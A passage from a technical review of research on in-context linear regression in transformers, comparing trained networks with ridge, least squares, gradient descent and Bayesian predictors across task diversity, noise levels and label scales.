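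Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and then quadrupling the batch size. With lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data made the networks less like ridge, as the reply predicts. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, it made them more like ridge, on both training tasks and new ones. The threshold where the effect changes sign is therefore between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. When they increased one and reduced the other to keep the number of sequences per task constant, the final networks behaved identically.

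A short calculation suggests that a prompt carries enough information to identify one task from a list of 2¹⁵. Under the Gaussian prior, the average information a prompt carries about w is half the expected value of log₂ det(I + XᵀX/σ²). For 16 examples in 8 dimensions, this is about 22 bits, and identifying one task among 2¹⁵ takes 15. The two priors therefore still make different predictions at the threshold, and the discrete-prior estimator still performed considerably worse than ridge on new tasks there.

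The same group also tested whether a network would move back toward the discrete-prior estimator late in training. They used a smaller 4-layer network, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and trained it for up to two million steps on batches of 512. With few training tasks, the network's distance from ridge fell until some step t*, then rose as the network approached the discrete-prior estimator. The time t* grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of training tasks, so quadrupling M slightly less than doubled t*. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, however, the distance kept falling until training ended, well past the step where the power law would place the minimum. Above the threshold, the learning curves looked like those of networks trained on unlimited tasks.

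This is good evidence against simple undertraining, with two reservations. The learning rate shrank to zero over each run, which would slow any late change, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. The power law also breaks a little below the threshold that the batch-size test gives for the same small network, so the two signs of a transition agree only roughly.

Raventós and colleagues also found evidence for the same conclusion in the networks' weights. They averaged the weights of a network trained on M tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks, and measured how far the averaged network's training loss exceeded the mean loss of the two originals. For small networks, the excess was small when M was about 2¹³ or more, which suggests that both kinds of training had reached much the same solution. With fewer tasks, the excess was large.

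### Blurred memories and the spaces between tasks

A network might fail to store a long list precisely and retain a blurred version of it. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed task vᵢ with a small Gaussian cloud of variance ε² centred on it. For one cloud, the posterior mean is

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λvᵢ), with λ = σ²/ε²

This is ridge regression that shrinks towards vᵢ instead of zero. The full estimator averages these solutions with weights that depend on how well each cloud fits the prompt. From 2¹³ tasks onwards, the transformer still did better than the estimator with the ε that gave the lowest error on new tasks.

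The control excludes blurring with fixed centres, but leaves open whether some looser form of memory lies behind the transition. Adding a cloud around every task raises the total variance of the prior from about 1 to 1 + ε², so this kind of blurring can never produce the population prior exactly. If the centres also shrink, to √(1 − ε²)vᵢ, the variance stays near 1, and at ε = 1 the prior is the standard Gaussian and the estimator is ridge. A memory whose centres shrink towards zero as it blurs would therefore change smoothly into the behaviour that the networks showed.

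Networks trained on few tasks do poorly on tasks that lie between the ones they were trained on. Raventós and colleagues took pairs of training tasks and interpolated between them, rescaling each intermediate vector to the pair's average length so that it would not be unusually short. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network's error matched the discrete-prior estimator's along the whole path and was well above ridge's in the middle. With 2¹⁰ tasks, the network beat the discrete-prior estimator in the middle but did worse than ridge. With 2¹⁵, it did as well as ridge.

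Increasing the number of dimensions gives a more demanding test of whether the networks succeed by covering the space of tasks. Covering the space as densely in 16 dimensions as in 8 requires roughly the square of the number of tasks needed in 8. Raventós and colleagues tested 16 and 32 dimensions with a larger network. They doubled the number of examples each time the dimension doubled, and raised the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. The last two columns of the table are calculations from that set-up.

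| Dimensions | Threshold found (tasks) | Tasks for equally dense coverage | Information in a full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 2¹⁴ | 2¹⁴ | 22 bits |
| 16 | about 2¹⁵ | 2²⁸ | 45 bits |
| 32 | about 2¹⁶ | 2⁵⁶ | 89 bits |

The threshold number of tasks grows about in proportion to the dimension, far more slowly than it would need to for the tasks to cover the space. With 2²⁰ tasks, the networks stayed about equally close to ridge in every dimension, while the discrete-prior estimator moved steadily away from it. Networks must therefore generalise at high M for some reason other than the task list becoming a fine enough grid.

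The threshold also depends on the network. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered it but made the network match ridge less closely. In the small network, adding capacity through more layers or wider embeddings raised the threshold, so the network kept using its list up to a higher point. The training distribution alone cannot explain this effect of capacity.

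Raventós and colleagues also drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution to test whether transformers default to ridge when the list of tasks gets too long. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the posterior mean under a Laplace prior is not ridge. The threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and beyond it, more data lowered the error on new Laplace tasks. This suggests that the networks learn the distribution the listed tasks came from. The evidence is weaker than in the Gaussian case because Raventós and colleagues had no exact Bayesian predictor and used a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as the standard.

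### Ridge behaviour that fades

Some networks learn to behave like ridge regression and later stop. Panwar and colleagues repeated the regression experiment and tracked the errors during training. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹ training tasks, the error on new tasks fell until it equalled both the error on training tasks and ridge's error. It then rose, and by the end of training it lay between the errors of ridge and the discrete-prior estimator. With 2¹² tasks or more, the networks generalised and showed no reversal. The reversal, which Panwar and colleagues call "forgetting" and others call transient generalisation, was stronger in higher dimensions.

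The verdict on a trained network can therefore depend on when it is tested. A network trained on 2⁹ tasks supports the population-prior claim if tested at the right moment, but counts against it later in training. This also makes the absence of a reversal at high M harder to interpret, since a reversal might take more training than anyone has tried.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explain the reversal with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. In that theory, the log odds of the discrete-prior solution over the ridge solution after N training samples are approximately

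N(L_ridge − L_list) − (c_list − c_ridge) ln N

L is a solution's average training loss and c is a measure of its complexity. The loss term grows in proportion to N, while the complexity term grows only as log N. The simpler ridge solution can therefore be favored at small N, but a solution with lower loss is favored once N is large enough. This implies that ridge is temporary at any finite M where the discrete-prior estimator has a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues instead expect a sharp and lasting transition as the number of sequences per task goes to infinity. No finite experiment can settle what happens in that limit, but a reversal above 2¹⁵ tasks in a longer run would be strong evidence against their prediction.

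### The argument over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian because they depart from the pretraining prior, and Panwar and colleagues likewise treat success on unseen tasks as a deviation from the Bayesian predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues object that the useful question is which assumptions make the behaviour Bayesian.

The two sides in this exchange accept the same measurements but disagree about where a prior may come from. If the prior must be the distribution of the training sequences, the networks above the threshold are not Bayesian. They are Bayesian if any prior is allowed, but then almost no regression result could refute the claim, since even early-stopped gradient descent would qualify.

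An intermediate defence is that a learner who had met 32,768 different weight vectors, and did not know that the list was complete, might reasonably conclude that they came from a Gaussian and expect new ones. But each vector recurs about 3,900 times, and a full prompt carries enough information to recognise it. A careful Bayesian with unlimited memory would notice the repetition and adopt the list as its prior. Defending the networks as Bayesian learners therefore requires a reason why they would not do the same, such as the memory needed to store the list.

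### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues build such a cost into their weighted average of the two predictors:

prediction = p × (discrete-prior estimator) + (1 − p) × (ridge), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

where η is the log odds in favour of the discrete-prior estimator after N training steps on M tasks:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_list^β − K_ridge^β)

ΔL is the average loss of ridge on the training distribution minus that of the discrete-prior estimator. It is positive and shrinks as M grows. K is the complexity of a predictor in bits, ideally the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so K is estimated as the size of the smallest file that any of four compression programs produced from the predictor's code and any data it needs. The discrete-prior estimator needs the list of tasks, so its complexity, K_list, rises with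 M. The constants α, β and γ are free parameters.

Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network behaves like ridge. As N grows, the loss term catches up and the weight moves to the discrete-prior estimator. A longer list delays this twice over, because it raises the complexity and lowers ΔL. The formula thus gives both the dependence on task diversity and the fading of ridge behaviour from one trade-off. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the two predictors have equal weight:

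N* = [ln 2 × (K_list^β − K_ridge^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple N*, even before the fall in ΔL.

They fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of training steps and task numbers and held back the rest. In linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. The fitted p correlated at 0.99 with a direct measure of where each network lay between the two predictors. The networks varied in width, context length and number of dimensions. This is an impressive fit for three constants, but most of the comparison covers points within one family of training runs, where behaviour changes smoothly.

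Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the formula's predictions beyond the fit, mainly on a simpler problem in which the prompt is a series of draws from an urn with several types of ball and the network predicts the next draw. As predicted, the networks moved towards the discrete-prior estimator along an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α), and changed fastest where the two predictors had equal weight. N* grew faster than in proportion to the number of urns, but showing this with 2⁹ urns took ten million steps, and the last two points strayed from the predicted curve. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β, meaning a lower penalty on complexity, which is consistent with the finding that larger networks keep to longer lists.

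Faster-than-proportional growth in N* does not necessarily conflict with the exponent of 0.47 in the regression experiment, because that exponent describes t*, a different time. The time t* is when the model comes closest to ridge, and N* is when it is halfway between the predictors. If N* does grow this fast in regression, models trained on more than 2¹⁵ tasks could need far longer than the longest runs so far to return to the list, and the threshold would then reflect how long people train.

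Wurgaft and colleagues go further, arguing that one of their results refutes the threshold claim. With 256 and 512 regression tasks, their networks moved closer to ridge and the discrete-prior estimator at the same time, but approached the latter faster. They argue that a shrinking distance from ridge therefore does not show that a network is turning into ridge.

The point about measurement is sound, because a network can move closer to ridge while putting more weight on the discrete-prior estimator. Suppose its predictions put weight p on the discrete-prior estimator and 1 − p on ridge, plus an unrelated error with mean square e. If the mean squared difference between the two predictors is 1, the network's squared distance from ridge is p² + e. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.2 and cuts e from 0.10 to 0.02, the squared distance falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

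This does not amount to a refutation. Lists of 256 and 512 tasks are far below both thresholds that Raventós and colleagues report, and in that range they also found that more training moves a network towards its list. The experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues stop at 4,096 tasks and use much less label noise, with variance 1/32 in 8 dimensions. Networks above the threshold also ended at a similar distance from ridge to networks trained on unlimited tasks, which have no list to move towards. This limits how much weight the list could be gaining undetected.

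### Could the trade-off account fail?

An account that combines two Bayesian predictors with an adjustable weight can describe networks that follow the list, networks that follow ridge, and networks on the line between them. The account would be empty if the weight could be chosen freely at every point. Because it uses only three constants for a whole grid of training runs, it can be tested, and it has had difficulties in several places.

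The clearest problem appears at the end of training. If the discrete-prior estimator has the lower loss, p must eventually approach 1, but in networks with a constant learning rate it often levelled off earlier. Wurgaft and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate during training could remove the plateau, though in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. They acknowledge that their assumptions do not cover this deviation. In three classification experiments, they also had to multiply the code length of the generalising predictor by five to get a good fit, which suggests that the length of compressed Python code is a rough measure of how simple a predictor is for a transformer.

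The fitted exponents differ from those of an exact Bayesian learner, which would count evidence in proportion to the number of samples (α = 0) and, under the standard prior over programs, have β = 1. Wurgaft and colleagues found that removing α made the formula put the move to the list much too early, and that removing β made it penalise complexity far too heavily. The data therefore rule out the literal Bayesian learner and fit a modified version in which evidence builds up more slowly and complexity is penalised less. The sizes of these two changes do not follow from the account.

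There is also a question about what happens within a prompt. The weight p depends on training and is the same for every prompt. A thorough Bayesian who was unsure whether tasks came from the list or from the Gaussian would update that weight on the examples as well, multiplying the odds by

P(prompt | list) / P(prompt | Gaussian)

On a new task, this ratio falls quickly. In 8 dimensions, the nearest of 1,024 Gaussian tasks to a new one is typically about 1.5 away. After 15 examples with noise variance 0.25, the labels are many orders of magnitude less likely under that nearest task than under the Gaussian prior. The prediction should by then match ridge regression, unless the prior odds overwhelmingly favored the list.

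Panwar and colleagues measured errors at this prompt length. Their networks trained on 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks matched neither predictor on new tasks but fell between them. Fully updated weights would have produced one predictor or the other on nearly every prompt. A fixed weight fits better, but it gives a blend of two Bayesian answers, which is not the Bayesian answer for someone unsure which prior is right. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from training tasks. They leave new tasks, where this difference would be simplest to test, for later work.

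As a description of how training moves a network between two predictors, the account explains much that the threshold result alone does not, including why longer lists and smaller networks favour ridge. It gives much less support to the idea that the network reasons as a Bayesian at every level. The account would become very hard to refute if its supporters responded to each misfit by adding a predictor or changing the complexity measure.

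### Training tasks from part of the sphere

Even an unlimited number of training tasks can cover only part of the task space. In *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew training weight vectors from a cap of the sphere and varied the cap's width. Networks trained on narrow caps worked only for tasks inside the cap, while those trained on wide enough caps worked for tasks anywhere on the sphere.

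Success over the whole sphere contradicts both Bayesian claims, which the list experiments cannot do. With a finite list, a defender can say that the network has recovered the wider distribution the list came from. Here the training tasks come from the cap, and their distribution gives no probability to tasks outside it. Given many examples of a task beyond the edge, a Bayesian with that prior would settle on a task at the edge and keep making errors. Least squares and ridge predict success over the whole sphere.

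The training loss only weakly penalizes a model for ignoring the edge of a wide cap. Most prompts with enough examples place the task well inside the cap, where a predictor with the cap as its prior gives nearly the same answer as one with the whole sphere as its prior. The whole-sphere predictor could plausibly be added to the trade-off account as a simpler alternative with slightly higher loss, but Wurgaft and colleagues have not fitted it. This possibility also shows how easily the list of candidate priors can grow. A related test confines the weights to a subspace, which has a sharper boundary.

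### Mixtures of function families

Panwar and colleagues chose a prior for which the Bayesian prediction differs from that of ridge regression. In their 10-dimensional tasks, the first weight was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine were standard normal. The labels had no noise, and each sequence had a new task.

One example shows how different the Bayesian answer is. Let a be the first coordinate of the input, r² the sum of the squares of the other nine, and y the label. Under the two possible values of the first weight, y is normal with mean 3a or −3a and variance r². The posterior mean of the first weight is therefore

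3 tanh(3ay / r²)

If a = 1 and r² = 9, Bayesian inference gives 2.28 for a label of 3 and 2.89 for a label of 6, while minimum-norm least squares gives 0.3 and 0.6. Gradient descent and Newton's method are also linear in the labels, so neither can produce the Bayesian pattern.

At every prompt length, the transformer's errors and implied weights almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian predictor for the mixture. The match in implied weights is the stronger result, and it holds even when the prompt does not yet determine the answer. It counts against any claim that these networks run one fixed least-squares method. It cannot separate the two prior claims, because every sequence had a new task. The network also shifted its weight between the two components as examples arrived, as Bayes' rule requires. Training had rewarded this shift, whereas no training prompt in the list experiments came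 from outside the list.

Panwar and colleagues also tested whether the prior comes from the data or from the architecture. They trained networks on sums of sine and cosine waves. When all the training functions could contain the same ten frequencies, the network showed no preference among them after two examples. When low frequencies were more common in the training mixture, the network favoured them, and when the imbalance was reversed, it favoured high ones. Any built-in bias toward smooth functions was too weak to detect in these experiments. The result concerns how a trained network makes predictions from a prompt, so it does not conflict with a preference for simple predictors during training.

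Panwar and colleagues ran a version of the list experiment with whole families of functions. Each function was a weighted sum of 10 terms, chosen from the 55 possible squares and pairwise products of 10 input coordinates, and functions with the same 10 terms formed a family. They trained transformers on between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible families. Transformers trained on few families did badly on unseen ones, while those trained on many did about equally well on seen and unseen families, though somewhat worse on seen families than those trained on few. With many families, the errors approached those of a transformer trained on all the families and those of the lasso, a form of least squares that favours solutions with few non-zero weights.

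Here too, transformers depart from the pretraining prior, this time in a problem where the general solution is not ridge regression. This makes it less likely that the original result depends on transformers being especially suited to ridge regression. Computing the exact Bayesian predictor would have taken too much compute, so the evidence for the match comes from prediction errors and approximate substitutes for that predictor.

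Wakayama and Suzuki measured how far a transformer's predictions were from the exact Bayesian prediction for a mixture of a linear and a non-linear family. Each training prompt had its own function, so adding prompts also added tasks. The mean squared gap over 1,000 test prompts generally shrank as they increased either the number of training prompts N or the prompt length p. A curve with one term in pN and another in 1/N explained 91% of the variation in the gap. Curves in N alone or p alone explained 3% or less, although the joint curve has an extra constant to fit.

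They also compared a well-trained network with two Bayesian predictors, one that had to infer the family from the prompt and one that was given the family in advance. The network stayed close to the first predictor, and after about three examples both were close to the second. Their theory predicts this quick convergence, since the probability of a wrong family falls exponentially with the number of examples when the families are distinct enough.

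The networks were compared with the predictor for the population mixture, although each was trained on a finite number of functions, as few as 500 in some runs. The gap between the networks and this predictor shrank as the number of training functions increased, which agrees with the population-prior claim. The experiment does not test what Raventós and colleagues tested, because no function reappeared in later prompts with new inputs, and the networks had much less opportunity to learn a list of the training functions.

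## Tests that change the noise level or the scale of the labels

Researchers who study label noise run two kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse. One is to train a new network at each noise level and test it at that level, which shows what the training loss rewards. The other is to train one network and test it at a noise level that never occurred in training, which shows how a fixed set of weights responds when the noise changes.

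### A new network for each noise level

Akyürek and colleagues retrained transformers on 8-dimensional regression tasks, varying both the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the weight vectors. They compared each network's predictions with those of ridge regression at several penalties, averaging over prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The best-matching penalty rose with the noise, and for every combination of σ² and τ² it was the Bayes-optimal penalty, σ²/τ².

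This rules out ordinary least squares as a description of the networks trained with noise, because a network running it would have matched a penalty of zero at every noise level. The test is also fairly sensitive, because short prompts often contain directions with small eigenvalues, where the penalty has the most effect.

The noisy-label experiment by Akyürek and colleagues doesn't separate the Bayesian account from the algorithmic one. Each network had its own weights, and the training loss is lowest for ridge with λ = σ²/τ². Training would push a network towards that solution whether it computed a posterior or solved (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy with λ stored as a constant. Training can adjust gradient descent in the same way. If a network takes a single gradient descent step of learned size η, the shrinkage factor f in a direction with eigenvalue s = 1 and τ² = 1 is η. Because the best factor falls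 from 0.8 to 0.5 when the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 1, retraining at the higher noise level would lower η to match, even though nothing in the network represents a prior or a penalty. Akyürek and colleagues compared their noisy-label networks with regularised linear models, but did not include gradient descent stopped after a tuned number of steps.

### Clean labels for a network trained on noise

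Hill and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional tasks with noisy labels, drawing a new Gaussian task for each prompt, and tested it on prompts with exact labels. Its error was similar to that of ridge regression, and higher than that of OLS or a second transformer trained on exact labels.

Comparing the two transformers is more informative than comparing a transformer with OLS. OLS recovers the task perfectly from 20 exact examples, so any network of limited precision would have higher error. The two transformers had the same design, but the one trained on noisy data did worse.

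Both Bayesian claims predicted this. They coincide here because no task recurs, and under both, the model still applies the ridge penalty from training. The resulting error can be noticeable. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is typically around 3.4. If the training noise had variance 1, ridge would multiply the weight in the corresponding direction by 0.77, giving a squared error of about 0.05 on a prompt where OLS has no error.

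A ridge algorithm with a stored penalty would give the same result, as would GD with a fixed number of steps. The result is evidence against OLS and against any method that sets its penalty from the prompt. Once a prompt has more than 20 noiseless examples, the least-squares fit leaves no residuals, so a method that measured the noise would estimate zero and drop the penalty. The network did not do this, which is unsurprising, since measuring a noise level that never varied in training would not have improved its predictions. Hill and colleagues do not state the noise variance, so their plot of average errors can't show whether the network's effective penalty had the Bayesian value.

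### Training on a mixture of noise levels

Estimating the noise level can improve a network's predictions if the level changes from prompt to prompt. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, trained linear transformers on such data. These are simplified networks with attention layers that lack softmax and no feedforward layers. Each prompt had 20 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew the standard deviation of the noise either uniformly between zero and some maximum, or from a few fixed values such as 1 and 3.

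They compared the networks with three versions of ridge regression:

- Constant ridge uses one penalty for all prompts, tuned to the mixture.
- Adaptive ridge fits OLS first, estimates the noise variance as Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/(n − d), where d is the number of dimensions, and uses the estimate as its penalty.
- Tuned adaptive ridge also multiplies that estimate by a constant and caps it, with both settings tuned to the mixture.

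The networks came in three kinds. The full version had unrestricted weight matrices, and the diagonal version had diagonal ones. The most restricted version, GD++, is von Oswald and colleagues' variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. For seven layers, the table gives the squared error minus that of a ridge predictor given the true noise level, so zero is ideal.

| Predictor | Noise 1 or 3 | Noise 1, 3 or 5 | Uniform, 0 to 2 | Uniform, 0 to 7 |
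|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ridge | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.066 | 0.530 |
| GD++ | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.066 | 0.530 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| Tuned adaptive ridge | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| Diagonal network | 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.059 |
| Full network | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

GD++ and constant ridge agree to three decimals for a reason. The predictions of GD++ are linear in the labels. For any such predictor, the expected squared error depends on the noise only through its average variance, so the best one is ridge with λ equal to that average. If noise levels 1 and 3 are equally common, the average variance is 5. GD++ therefore reached the lowest error open to a linear method. (In one of the ten mixtures tested, the reported loss of GD++ is slightly below that of constant ridge, 0.344 against 0.365. The argument does not allow this, so it is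 probably a sampling or tuning error.)

The full and diagonal networks did far better than this limit, so their predictions must depend non-linearly on the labels. That rules out OLS, ridge with a fixed penalty, fixed-step GD and iterative Newton. Among the results on changed noise, this is the strongest evidence against the usual forms of the procedure claim.

Whether the networks are Bayesian is harder to say, because Vladymyrov and colleagues did not compare them with the Bayesian predictor. They describe the problem as having no obvious closed-form solution, but with two noise levels the predictor is a weighted average of two ridge solutions. The weight on each level is proportional to its prior probability times the density of the labels under a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance τ²XXᵀ + σ²I. This predictor is quick to compute and gives the lowest error possible without knowing the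 noise level. Without that minimum error for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the full network's remaining 0.010 was avoidable.

The table does give some indirect support to the Bayesian reading. When the noise level was either 1 or 3, the full network's loss was half that of tuned adaptive ridge, but the two had equal losses when the noise level was uniform between 0 and 2. Adaptive ridge uses a noise estimate of 2 unchanged, even if training contained only 1 and 3. A predictor that has learned the possible values can correct that estimate, which helps most when the values are few and far apart.

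Vladymyrov and colleagues also plotted the error at each noise level. Constant ridge and GD++ did poorly over much of the range because they don't adjust to each prompt's noise level. Adaptive ridge was perfect without noise and got worse as the noise rose. Its tuned version lost accuracy in the middle of the range. The full and diagonal networks with at least three layers did well throughout the range.

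Among networks trained on noise levels 1 and 3, the full network had lower error than the diagonal one at those levels but higher error at levels absent from training. One would expect this kind of reversal under the local-approximation claim, since the full network's extra flexibility improved only its behaviour at the noise levels included in the training loss.

### How attention can measure noise

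A linear attention layer can sum products across the examples, so it can compute the sum of squared labels, Σyᵢ². With standard normal inputs, this sum is n(‖w‖² + σ²) on average, so it rises with the noise. The layer can then multiply every label by 1 + ωΣyᵢ², where ω is a learned number. A negative ω shrinks the predictions more when the labels are noisier, much as ridge regression does.

The sum also rises when the weight vector is long, so on its own it is a poor measure of noise. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe another method that avoids this problem. One layer adds to each input a multiple of its own label times Σyⱼxⱼ, and the next layer takes a GD step. To a first approximation, this multiplies the step size by 1 + ωΣrᵢ², where the rᵢ are the residuals of the OLS fit. Noisy prompts then get smaller steps, which has the same effect as stopping early.

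They also prove that two layers are enough for two noise levels in a limiting case. The number of examples goes to infinity while the inputs shrink, so that XᵀX becomes the identity matrix and each label consists almost entirely of noise. The average squared label then equals σ², and the best shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + σ²). One layer takes a GD step and the other rescales the result, which gives a factor of the form a + bσ². Training can set a and b so that this factor equals the best one at both noise levels.

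For noise levels 1 and 3, the solution is 0.55 − 0.05σ², a straight line through two points on a curve. The table compares this line with the factors that two other predictors would use in the same limit. One is adaptive ridge. The other is a Bayesian predictor that allows only noise levels 1 and 3 in its prior and settles on whichever level makes the labels more probable.

| True noise level | Adaptive ridge | Two-layer network | Bayesian with levels 1 and 3 |
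|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 (trained) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 3 (trained) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

All three are optimal at the noise levels used in training and disagree at every other level. At noise level 4, the two-layer network reverses the sign of its estimate. A deeper network may not follow a straight line, but the same comparison would work, and the plots by noise level already contain most of the necessary measurements.

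### Multiplying the labels

Rescaling the labels leaves the best ridge penalty unchanged, unlike changing the noise level alone. Multiplying every label by 10 is equivalent to multiplying both the weight vector and the noise by 10. The noise variance σ² and the weight variance τ² both rise by a factor of 100, so λ = σ²/τ² stays the same. A network that applied the Bayesian ridge formula for its training distribution would therefore also be optimal on the rescaled prompts.

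Without noise, the error in the weights is (I − ηXᵀX)^k w for GD after k steps and λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹w for ridge. Each is a fixed matrix times w, so making the labels ten times larger makes the squared error a hundred times larger. With enough examples, OLS leaves only rounding errors, whose squares grow by approximately the same factor.

The tenfold test in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* used noiseless prompts with 20 examples in 5 dimensions and a 12-layer transformer that had to output the weight vector itself. At test time the weights came from a wider distribution, so the labels grew with them, but the input distribution stayed the same. The eigenvalues of XᵀX always lay between 1 and 25, so one step size suits GD on every prompt. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of about 10⁸, a million times more than it could have risen under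 GD, ridge or OLS. The transformer therefore did not apply an exact version of any of them at every scale.

The factor by which the error rises depends on how accurate the network was before scaling. After tenfold scaling, a network that answered zero for every weight would have a squared error of 100 per weight. If its error on familiar prompts had been 10⁻⁶, the error would have risen by a factor of 10⁸. A network that started out less accurate could fail just as completely and show a much smaller factor, so error relative to the size of the labels is a better measure for comparing networks.

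Another experiment in the same work shows that a model that fails at a new label scale can still compute something very close to GD at the old one. A linear attention network was trained directly on the GD update, to near machine precision, and then applied repeatedly to solve whole problems. This worked on problems from the training distribution, but the iterations diverged once the spread of the problems' weights exceeded four times its training value. A gated convolutional network trained on the same task held up far better.

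Scaling the inputs also scales the labels, because y = w·x. Hill and colleagues multiplied the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10 and found that the errors of OLS and ridge hardly changed, while the transformer's errors grew rapidly away from the training scale. Training on scales 1, 2 and 3 together substantially reduced these errors. The result counts against the idea that the transformer implements OLS or ridge, but not against the idea that it implements fixed-step GD, which can also diverge when the inputs grow.

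### Where the predictions stop growing

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) examined what models predict when they fail. The training tasks were straight lines, f(x) = ax + b, with a and b drawn from a standard normal distribution. At test time they raised the standard deviation of a and b, which changes the prior variance but leaves the noise at zero. Two exact points determine a line, so OLS and the Bayesian predictor for the Gaussian prior both remain exact.

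The average squared error of a 12-layer transformer was 0.0 to one decimal place when the standard deviation was 2, 0.3 when it was 3, and 73.5 when it was 10. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 199 in the last case. The predictions stopped at fixed limits, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. For the line f(x) = 10x, the 12-layer network's predictions never went beyond about ±13.7, and a 6-layer network's stopped at about ±12.

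Their networks trained on uniform distributions give a sharper test, because a uniform prior from −5 to 5 excludes any slope above 5. Suppose the prompt contains exact points on the line 9x. No task under this prior fits them, but a Bayesian who allowed for a little noise would settle on a slope of 5 and predict about 10 at x = 2. The network instead followed 9x closely, which means a prediction near 18 at x = 2. Its output flattened at about 30, which is the largest label that training could have produced (5 × 5 + 5).

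The correct slope of 9 contradicts a literal reading of the pretraining-prior claim, and the flattening contradicts a literal reading of the least-squares account. The limit applied to the labels rather than the tasks, so the network could handle an unfamiliar line if its labels were of a familiar size. Training on wider distributions moved the limits outwards but made the networks less accurate on small values.

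The architecture is part of the explanation. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, point out that a standard transformer rescales its last internal vector to a fixed size before it computes a prediction. The rescaled vectors all lie in a closed, bounded region, and a continuous function on such a region has a maximum. So each network has a bound B that its predictions never exceed, whatever the prompt. This shows, without any experiment, that no network of this kind can compute OLS or ridge at every label scale, so the literal claim is false for it.

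The bound only partly explains the error, however. Naim and colleagues trained a network without the final rescaling, and its error still grew sharply with the size of the coefficients. They found that attention can also concentrate on a small part of the prompt when the data are unfamiliar, so the prediction depends less on the other examples.

They also compared their standard network with kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to functions built from similarities between inputs. Its predictions are linear in the labels. The networks were trained on lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested on a wider range, from −r to r.

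| Predictor | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 10 | Growth from r = 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 | about 3,000,000 times |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 | about 105 times |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.057 | 0.230 | about 115 times |
| Always predicting zero (calculated) | 0.44 | 1.78 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 100 times |

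Both kernel methods came close to the expected factor of 100. The transformer was more accurate than either at r = 1, but at r = 10 its error was about 60% of the error from always predicting zero.

Naim and colleagues tried to remedy the failure by dividing the labels in each prompt by their typical size, then multiplying the prediction by the same number. They report that this changed the size of the errors but did not remove the failure. This is surprising because exact rescaling gives the network the same prompts whatever r is, so its relative error should no longer depend on r. Any remaining failure must have a cause other than the size of the labels.

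### Changing the prior when the labels are noisy

The tests of label scale and prior variance above all used exact labels, for which the Gaussian prior's variance makes no difference once there are enough examples. With noise it does. For a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the posterior mean, as derived in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025), is

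ŵ = (XᵀX/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)

A Bayesian network would keep the μ₀ and Σ₀ of its training distribution, so it would make avoidable errors when the test distribution is different. Take a direction with s = 1, noise variance 0.25 and a training prior of variance 1, so that f = 0.80. If the test weights have variance 100, the expected squared error is 4.16, against 0.25 for the best penalty. The population-prior claim predicts this larger error, so such a test should compare the network with ridge regression that uses the training penalty. The gap between the two errors shrinks in longer prompts, because XᵀX grows with the number of examples and Σ₀⁻¹ does not.

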